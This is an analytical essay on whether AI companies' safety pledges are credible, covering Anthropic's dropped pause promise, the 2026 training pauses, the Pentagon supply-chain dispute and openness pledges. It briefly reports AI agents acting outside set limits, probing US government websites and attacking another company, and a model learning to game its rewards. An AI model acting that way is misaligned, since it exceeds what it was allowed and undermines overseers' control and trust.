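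### Whether it was ever a commitment

Some critics say that Anthropic's employees had presented the policy as binding. In October 2023 one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*, addressed to people who wanted AI development to stop. A reader could fairly have concluded that Anthropic had accepted a form of pause. These critics add that a promise the company can revise whenever it likes is not a commitment. Another critic, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought that Anthropic had always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about present harms, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

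Holden Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments before joining Anthropic, and others reply that revision and escape clauses were always part of the idea. Anthropic's earlier policies support this. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. From October 2024 it also said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

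But to use that clause, Anthropic would have had to point to a rival whose conduct seriously endangered the world, and to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy instead, so it didn't have to show that those conditions had been met.

Anthropic's policy was a weak commitment, because only the embarrassment of dropping the promise held the company to it. That embarrassment seems to have done little commercial harm, since Anthropic's sales continued to grow very quickly. The promise did force Anthropic to explain itself in public, so critics go too far in calling such a promise worthless. If half of sincere companies in its position would have dropped the promise, and 80% of opportunistic ones, the likelihood ratio for sincerity is 0.625. An observer who gave Anthropic a 30% chance of being sincere would then lower that to 21%.

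**The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.** Under any if-then policy, the company that would have to pay for the safeguards also runs the tests. It may have to delay a product if it finds that a model has crossed the threshold, but it can carry on if it finds the evidence unclear, and outsiders can rarely prove it wrong. The closer a model comes to the threshold, the more money depends on how somebody reads an ambiguous result. Anthropic could have avoided its commitment less visibly by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. That counts in its favor, since fewer people would have noticed weak definitions.

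### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other companies promised less than Anthropic or left themselves more room.

| Company | What it said about stopping | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In December 2023, it would not further develop a model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards | Since April 2025, it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
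| Google DeepMind | Its response to a dangerous model "may" include putting development on hold | In February 2025, it said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Meta | In February 2025, it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce | The model must "uniquely" enable the catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from the promise |

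By mid-2025, all four companies had some form of escape clause that applied if a competitor behaved recklessly. Each clause is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that the least careful developer could release the others from their promises.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached its framework's critical threshold for hacking. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI made this announcement even though its framework gave it a reason to prefer a lower rating and it could have called the evidence preliminary and waited.

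### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer and fall after a series of incidents in which AI models acted outside the limits their developers or testers had set. They mostly paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
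| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | One very large reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI, from September 25 | Training and evaluation of its newest models, and their use of tools | ChatGPT and paid access for developers | At most four weeks |
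| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and hacking tests of them | Other training, customer products | "Several weeks" for the training, with some parts still paused on August 31 |

None of these pauses stopped all of a company's development. OpenAI disclosed the first two on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Fortune (2026) noted that work on customer products had continued. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

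In September, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reuters reported that OpenAI had resumed by October 23, after tightening security and cutting off internet access (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

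On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical threshold and announced that the model would be available soon. Astra was on sale by September 11, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described the strain its users were putting on OpenAI's computers. The release came no more than five weeks after OpenAI first warned about the model.

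OpenAI had disclosed this. According to Liu, Altman said in August that a new model was still coming soon and that the halt would affect later releases. OpenAI also reported that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and it restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. But OpenAI chose the tests and decided what result was good enough. The August pause may have made Astra safer, but it seems to have delayed the product by weeks at most.

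On August 14, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement four days later and called it "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two.

On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents it had reported on July 30. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic gave no exact dates, but a pause of several weeks between the end of July and the end of August was probably under way on August 14.

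The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic could have believed it had no obligation to pause its models as a whole, and still chosen to stop some risky parts of their training. But the first statement would still have given readers the wrong impression. If Anthropic knew by then that it had paused some training, it should have said so.

The delay in disclosing the pause reflects somewhat poorly on Anthropic's candor, but it is mild evidence that the company did not pause for publicity. A company that did would have announced the pause at once. Anthropic told the public only after OpenAI had received credit for something similar, so publicity explains the disclosure better than the decision to pause. The day after the disclosure, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing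 body* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests had exposed one of the summer's incidents, did not get to examine the model before the launch.

Anthropic also described earlier slowdowns that had little to do with public pressure. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models practice, for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some of this would have been in its commercial interest anyway, because broken tasks produce worse models and a security breach would be very expensive. Still, Anthropic gave up a good deal of product work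 before the summer's incidents put pressure on it to do so.

### What a pause costs

In August, OpenAI did not say how much its new security standards had cost in total. Liu reports that the company had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which implies spending of about $19 billion, or $1.46 billion a week. The rest of the estimate depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

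| Cost to OpenAI | Assumptions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing lost in a two-week halt | The halted training is 10% of spending, and half its value is lost because the chips can do other work | $146 million |
| Later sales lost | The halt delays a future model by two weeks, and that model would have raised sales by 10% | $103 million |
| New monitoring, per year | Half of the same training budget goes on monitored activity, and monitoring adds 20% | $760 million |

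On these figures, the two-week halt cost about $250 million, roughly half a week's revenue. The monitoring would cost more than that within four months. It is also an installment cost, which OpenAI has to keep paying after press coverage ends. Outsiders can therefore gauge how much OpenAI is giving up for safety by checking whether it is still running the monitoring a year later. OpenAI says the 20% is a current estimate that varies widely between workloads.

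The possible gains were large too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies were preparing to list their shares at valuations around $1 trillion. If looking responsible added 0.025% to such a valuation, OpenAI would recover the $250 million, and an opportunistic company would be as willing to pause as a sincere one. It isn't clear that investors wanted a pause, though. Liu reports that some OpenAI investors were already disappointed that its sales were growing so much more slowly than Anthropic's. A pause might have worried them more.

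### Why they paused

What OpenAI stopped, and how, is consistent with real alarm. It shut down the riskiest work first, let each project restart only after checking it, and moved safety research into the new secure environments ahead of other work. It also held back its largest run for longer than the rest. A company that wanted only publicity could have announced a two-week pause and changed little. However, alarm doesn't require unusual virtue, because any competent business would want to stop and find out why after models had attacked another company.

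Staff pressure probably contributed to OpenAI's pause. Axios reported that several senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left the company, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate but argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause is evidence about the researchers' views and bargaining power, and OpenAI's caution will last only as long as those researchers are hard to replace.

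OpenAI plainly considered publicity when announcing its pauses. It gave Axios the Astra news first, and Altman gave TIME an interview on the day of the August announcement. Nolan wrote that the two companies appeared to be competing to look the most concerned with safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. But the second halt was poor publicity, because OpenAI announced it within hours of disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites. The announcement also came three days after Trump had met some of the companies' leaders, which would have been an odd time to seek attention for it.

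When computing power is scarce, a pause is cheap because the company can use its training chips to serve customers instead. By September 11, OpenAI had so little spare capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. That shortage came from Astra's users, so it can't explain a halt that began before Astra went on sale, though it could have made the September halt less costly. But OpenAI also added monitoring that used more computing power, which a company short of chips would have avoided if it could.

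**A poor training run** is the hardest explanation to rule out. Liu quotes web users who wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the industry's standard excuse for disappointing results. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 under new security rules, which would be strange if the run had simply been going badly, though the company may also have fixed something in the meantime. In September it announced that it would not resume the affected run and would begin a new one with more safety training, according to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026). Abandoning a run wastes everything spent on it, so this looks like OpenAI's most expensive choice of the year, but a company would also abandon a run that had failed. An outside reviewer who saw the training records from before the halt could settle whether the run was going badly.

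These causes can operate together. At OpenAI, alarm and staff pressure explain the decision to stop better than the other three causes, while publicity explains much of how the company presented that decision. Much less is known about Anthropic's reasons because it said little about its pause at the time.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In a letter published on July 28, some employees asked for something more dependable than pauses that each company decides on for itself. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune (2026) reported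 that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years, partly because so many people inside the companies were willing to sign. The letter is weaker evidence of the companies' sincerity, because it asked for the ability to slow down if that became necessary, and no company had to slow down in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up very little by endorsing it, particularly as refusing would have annoyed hundreds of their own staff. Signing was riskier for an employee of Meta, whose chief executive was arguing for wide access to AI, than for an employee of Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed too. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous, which suggests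 some saw a risk.

Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. The letter may have encouraged the pauses, but OpenAI had already restricted its research systems before it, immediately after the Hugging Face attack.

The letter fits the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to pause alone, which was that pausing works only if others do it too. A company that meant this should then have worked for a joint pause. In June Anthropic proposed a way for leading laboratories to slow or pause together, though under strict conditions, according to Fudan University, and on August 31 it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. These steps make the February decision look more like a change of method than a loss of interest. However, the mechanism doesn't exist, and Anthropic can go on training until it does. Steven Adler, a former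 OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the temporary pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company's reputation. Its signers wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its safety branding to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also objected to Anthropic pitching self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

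The complaint about self-improving AI is the most serious. Anthropic's defense is that others would build the same thing with less care, so its withdrawal would make the world more dangerous. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) argues that anyone who relies on this defense takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race, and that Anthropic's leaders haven't met that duty. He doesn't claim to know whether the defense is right. Anthropic can point to its June proposal and its support for binding laws. Whether that is enough depends on how much a company should sacrifice for a small chance of ending the race, which is disputed even among people who agree about the danger.

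The signers are right that Anthropic weakened its most important safety pledge, but it is unfair to say Anthropic made the February revision "quietly", because it announced the change in a long public post that listed the policy's failures. "Quietly" better describes how Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025. Anthropic has insisted that its commitment to developing AI safely hasn't changed, which is true only if the commitment was to safety in general and not to a particular promise.

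The signers include both Max Tegmark, who wants to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. A few have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, but it is hard to see what Steven Pinker or a Fields medalist would gain. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than the length of the list suggests. Most of them had seen the same public record as everyone else, so their signatures show how they judged that record but add no new facts about Anthropic. They may also have disagreed about what was wrong, since an accelerationist can object to Anthropic's hypocrisy about danger while believing the danger is imaginary.

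The timing raises the same question about the Center that critics ask about Anthropic, which is whether its position is sincere or opportunistic. The Center presumably chose the day before trading to get attention, and it succeeded, but that doesn't make the accusations false. A company that is "not safe" may also be sincere, since it can believe everything it says about danger and still do something reckless.

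### A pause without a promise

No outsider could have demanded OpenAI's two-week pause, while Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026 promised to pause but never led to a pause under its own terms. To compare them, we can use some invented percentages and an observer who starts with a 30% estimate that a company is sincere.

| Evidence | Sincere companies that would do it | Opportunistic companies that would do it | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
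|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to pause while no model is near the threshold | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Pauses without having promised to | 70% | 45% | 1.6 | 40% |
| Pauses because it promised to, when stopping is expensive | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 59% |

The pause is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the promise because the company has actually given something up. Anthropic gave up almost nothing when it made its promise in 2023, and the promise brought it recruits and goodwill. Most of what outsiders could learn from the promise came later, when keeping it threatened to become expensive.

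A completed pause does not oblige a company to pause again. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, by choice or because they have to. Legislators and employees deciding whether to rely on a company need to know what it will do about its next dangerous model, and a promise with a penalty for breaking it would be better evidence of that than even repeated voluntary pauses.

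OpenAI came closest to keeping a promise to pause in 2026 when it decided on August 7 to halt Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules. Its framework required stronger safeguards for a critical model during development, and OpenAI slowed down to provide them. The pause was partial and short, so its ratio should be well below the 3.3 in the table. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The summer's pauses will be more credible if the new version still requires OpenAI to stop when safeguards aren't ready. Dropping that requirement would be the same retreat that Anthropic made in February.

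## Limits on military and surveillance use

The federal government both regulates AI companies and buys from them, so a company that limits military use risks offending a regulator that is also a customer. OpenAI, Meta and Google have each dropped such limits since 2024. Anthropic loosened its own terms but kept two limits, and in February 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut it off from all federal work.

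### The limits that companies dropped

| Company | Date | What it dropped | Stated reason | Political timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 10, 2024 | A ban on "military and warfare" uses | Simpler rules, and room for national security work that fit its mission | Under Biden, ten months before the election |
| Meta | November 4, 2024 | A ban on "military, warfare" uses of its Llama models, but only for American agencies and their contractors | Helping the United States and its allies stay ahead in AI | The day before the election |
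| Google | February 4, 2025 | A 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI | Fifteen days after Trump took office |

OpenAI still banned using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. Its first reason for the change explains little, since few rules are simpler than a ban on military use. OpenAI was more candid in its second reason, because it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The change came too early to be a concession to Trump, and the prospect of government business explains it better.

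Three days before Meta's change, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military were using an older Llama model. Meta's ban evidently hadn't stopped them, but it did stop American agencies that respected the license, which was a good reason to lift it. Lifting it also gave Meta an answer to critics in Washington who thought open weights helped China. Meta didn't yet know who would win the election, and either candidate would probably have welcomed the change, so we can infer little about its motives from the date.

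Google's timing looks worse. The company made its pledge after thousands of employees protested its work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon. Competition with China wasn't new when Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, though DeepSeek's release had just made it more visible. Helping democracies compete also doesn't explain why Google dropped its pledge on surveillance. Google's leaders may sincerely have decided that the war in Ukraine had made a ban on weapons work outdated, but a friendlier market for defense contracts explains both deletions.

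### How the Pentagon dispute began

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means or see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

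That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The same month, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports connected the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon said the question made it doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

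On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

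Anthropic refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values and that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He made a narrower claim about weapons, that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved.

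At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On the morning of March 4, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day.

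### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said it had secured the safeguards Anthropic had failed to get, 9to5Mac reported. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's stand before signing, and some ChatGPT users accused OpenAI of opportunism, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI may have thought that a contract with some safeguards was better than leaving classified work to a supplier that wanted none. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. But OpenAI also took over a rival's work within hours. Amodei, who as a competitor had a reason to belittle the deal, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a post to employees that later leaked. He had written the post within hours of the government's announcements, and he apologized for it in a statement on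 March 5.

The contract's wording could help outsiders judge between them. To match Anthropic's limits, the contract would have to prohibit some uses that the law allows, such as assembling profiles of Americans from purchased data. A clause that prohibits only illegal surveillance would add no restriction beyond "all lawful uses".

### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2018 law has a broader definition, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use.

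In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had backed away from the memo's central claim, that Anthropic might have a secret way into models the Pentagon was already running. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

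The Washington court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so it could restrict what the Pentagon's system does. The majority held that the 2018 law covers this even if the company's intentions are noble. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes.

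The rulings don't directly conflict. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law, while the California ruling set aside the other designation and found the wider bans unlawful. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

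### Whether a supplier should set the terms

The government argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the country fights, within the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also need to know that a tool will work during an operation. According to the Pentagon's negotiator, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If that account is right, the worry about a veto was reasonable.

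Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Companies often refuse to sell a product for some purpose, and the customer goes elsewhere. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The lawyer's reply is strong when several suppliers have comparable models and weaker when one is far ahead. It also doesn't settle who should decide when the law is out of date. Amodei's answer is that a company may decline in the meantime, which gives an unelected executive some influence over policy. The government's answer lets officials use any power Congress hasn't yet thought to limit.

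The Pentagon had a good case for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for trying to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. We can't judge whether Anthropic was sincere from the strength of either case.

### What the refusal cost and earned

| Side | Item | Amount | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The 2025 Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | This is a ceiling |
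| Cost | Revenue in 2026 from Pentagon work | Hundreds of millions of dollars at risk | Anthropic's own estimate |
| Cost | All revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" at risk | Assumes the bans stay in force |
| Gain | Rank among free iPhone apps | From about 42nd in early February to first | Most of the climb came before the refusal |
| Gain | Free users | Up more than 60% from January to early March | Anthropic's own figure |
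| Gain | Paid subscribers | More than doubled over the same period | Anthropic's own figure |

The revenue estimates come from statements that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, made to the court in March, which The Standard quoted in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic was asking for an emergency order, so it had a reason to emphasize the damage. Days earlier, it had told customers that the designation was narrow. The two statements are compatible, because Rao's larger figure allowed for customers who read Hegseth's announcement literally. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) that a literal reading would have stopped even Nvidia, which does business with the military, from selling chips to Anthropic.

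Some of the damage was real. The California court found that more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

But the worst of Rao's forecast doesn't seem to have come true. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by about the start of June, according to Particle News. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in its prospectus that fall, the company still wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the dispute. If it had already lost billions, it would probably have had to say so. The prospectus also describes export restrictions, imposed by the Commerce Department rather than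 the Pentagon, that made Anthropic disable two models for all customers in June.

Anthropic's revenue in February is the better guide to what it thought it was risking. A loss of $3 billion would have been about 21% of a year's revenue at that month's rate. The same loss looks much smaller at the third-quarter rate reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, when Anthropic took in $3 billion in a little over two weeks.

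**Customers.** Claude became the most popular iPhone app the day after Trump's order. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But an Anthropic spokesperson said in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* that the app had been in the top ten almost every day since February 8, more than two weeks before the refusal. KQ2 mentions other likely causes, including product updates and a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI. If the refusal itself brought in a million subscribers paying $20 a month, for example, they would add $240 million a year in revenue, which could offset much of the lost Pentagon work but not a loss of billions.

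**Recruits and public support.** The effect on hiring is harder to measure. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests the refusal impressed the people Anthropic most wants to hire. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket also lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and several technology trade associations. Thayer's was the only brief for the government. Many of Anthropic's supporters were defending free speech or contractors' rights, so their support doesn't mean they agreed with its limits.

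### Judging the refusal

Anthropic knew unusually clearly what it risked by refusing. Before the talks broke down, a senior official said the administration would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price", according to Scientific American. Hegseth then described the likely punishment to Amodei in person, and Amodei listed the threats in his refusal. Anthropic may still have thought the threats were a bluff. Amodei called the two main ones contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called the Pentagon's position "incoherent". Anthropic may also have expected the courts to protect it, as they partly did.

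It is disputed whether accepting the terms would have spared Anthropic the punishment. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and the California court took this as a concession that accepting on February 27 wouldn't have helped. But Anthropic's sincerity depends on what it believed when it refused, and Hegseth had just told it that agreeing would avoid the punishment. Anthropic also kept refusing after the punishment began. It said on February 27 that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and it was still in court in November. An opportunistic company that had refused because it thought the threat was a bluff could have settled in March, when the Pentagon thought a deal was close.

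The two limits were narrow. Anthropic accepted operational planning, cyber operations and partly autonomous weapons. It offered to help make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, and its surveillance limit protects only Americans. By its own account, the limits had never hindered the military's use of its models. Anthropic therefore gave up almost nothing by keeping them until the government demanded their removal, so their existence before 2026 is weak evidence of sincerity. Their narrowness makes Anthropic's later refusal to remove them stronger evidence, because it could have deleted two clauses it had no means of enforcing, and outsiders might never have noticed a difference in how the military used Claude.

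Anthropic's publicity makes its motives harder to judge. If the California court is right that the government was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, the company might have faced a milder response by refusing quietly. Amodei instead published a statement and gave interviews, which increased both the risk of punishment and the reward in customers and goodwill. A company that cared only about the limits might have said less. But officials were also criticizing Anthropic in the press, and a company facing a public ultimatum has an honest reason to explain itself.

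Suppose that 60% of sincere companies and 12% of opportunistic ones would have refused. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which would raise a 30% estimate that Anthropic holds these limits sincerely to 68%. An observer who thinks Anthropic expected courts to block the bans and customers to reward it might choose 70% and 35% instead, which gives a ratio of 2 and raises the estimate only to 46%. The 68% estimate seems closer to the truth, because Anthropic couldn't have known in February that a judge would block the bans within a month or that its sales would more than triple by June.

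That estimate applies only to the two limits. On February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic also published the revised scaling policy that dropped its promise to pause. The Pentagon hadn't asked for that change and didn't soften its demands in response, so the change probably wasn't an attempt to placate it. A more likely explanation is that keeping each promise carried a different risk. Keeping the military limits put one group of customers at risk, while keeping the pause promise could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers. The public also understands "no mass surveillance" more easily than a threshold in a safety framework, so an opportunistic company would expect more credit for keeping the limits and less blame for dropping the promise.

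## Promises of openness

How much a company gives up by promising openness depends on what it has. A developer whose model trails its rivals' can release the weights and lose very little, even though the promise looks like a sacrifice. The leading developer would be handing competitors the product its customers pay for.

### What a company can open

A company can open its weights, its research or its safety results without opening the others. OpenAI publishes long reports on the risks of models whose weights it has not released. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop. People could download and alter it, but Meta didn't release everything used to make it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

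Companies also call models "open source" when their licenses don't qualify. An open-source software license lets anyone use the program for any purpose. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) lists the conditions on Muse Spark Open, a much larger model that Meta released in October. Anyone who builds a product on it must display "Built with Muse" and follow an acceptable use policy, and a company that makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate license. A register entry for a promise of openness should therefore specify which model it covers, what the company will release and on what terms.

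### What opening a model costs

Suppose that opening a model costs its developer half of what it earns by selling access, because customers can run the model themselves or find a cheaper host. Suppose that opening it also brings in $100 million through easier hiring and sales of other products. If the leading company earns $2 billion from its best model, it loses $900 million overall by opening it. A company in fifth place that earns $100 million from its model gains $50 million. The free model may also force the leader to cut its prices, which the company in fifth place would probably welcome.

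A company that makes its money from advertising, cloud services or chips has even less to lose from openness, since cheap models can increase demand for what it sells. A leader also has more to lose by publishing research, because its methods are more worth copying. Rivals learn much less about how to build a model from safety research, so a company that keeps its weights closed for commercial reasons can still publish its safety results.

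The most useful test is whether a company stays open once it has something valuable to keep to itself. In a hypothetical case, 80% of companies that sincerely believe in openness and 70% of opportunistic ones would open a model that trails the leaders. Opening such a model would raise the estimated probability that a company is sincere from 30% to only 33%. If 40% of sincere companies and 5% of opportunistic ones would open the best model in the world, opening it would raise the probability from 30% to 77%.

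European law makes the test harder to pass. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover the most advanced ones. Companies lose that legal benefit at about the point where openness begins to cost them most.

### Meta from Llama to Muse

| Date | What Meta said or released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
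| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, with a letter from Zuckerberg arguing for open source | Open |
| July 2025 | A statement that it would be "careful about what we choose to open source" | No release |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 10, 2026 | Muse Glimmer, with a promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 | Open |
| September 2, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta wouldn't say whether it would open them |
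| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder, its most capable series | Closed |
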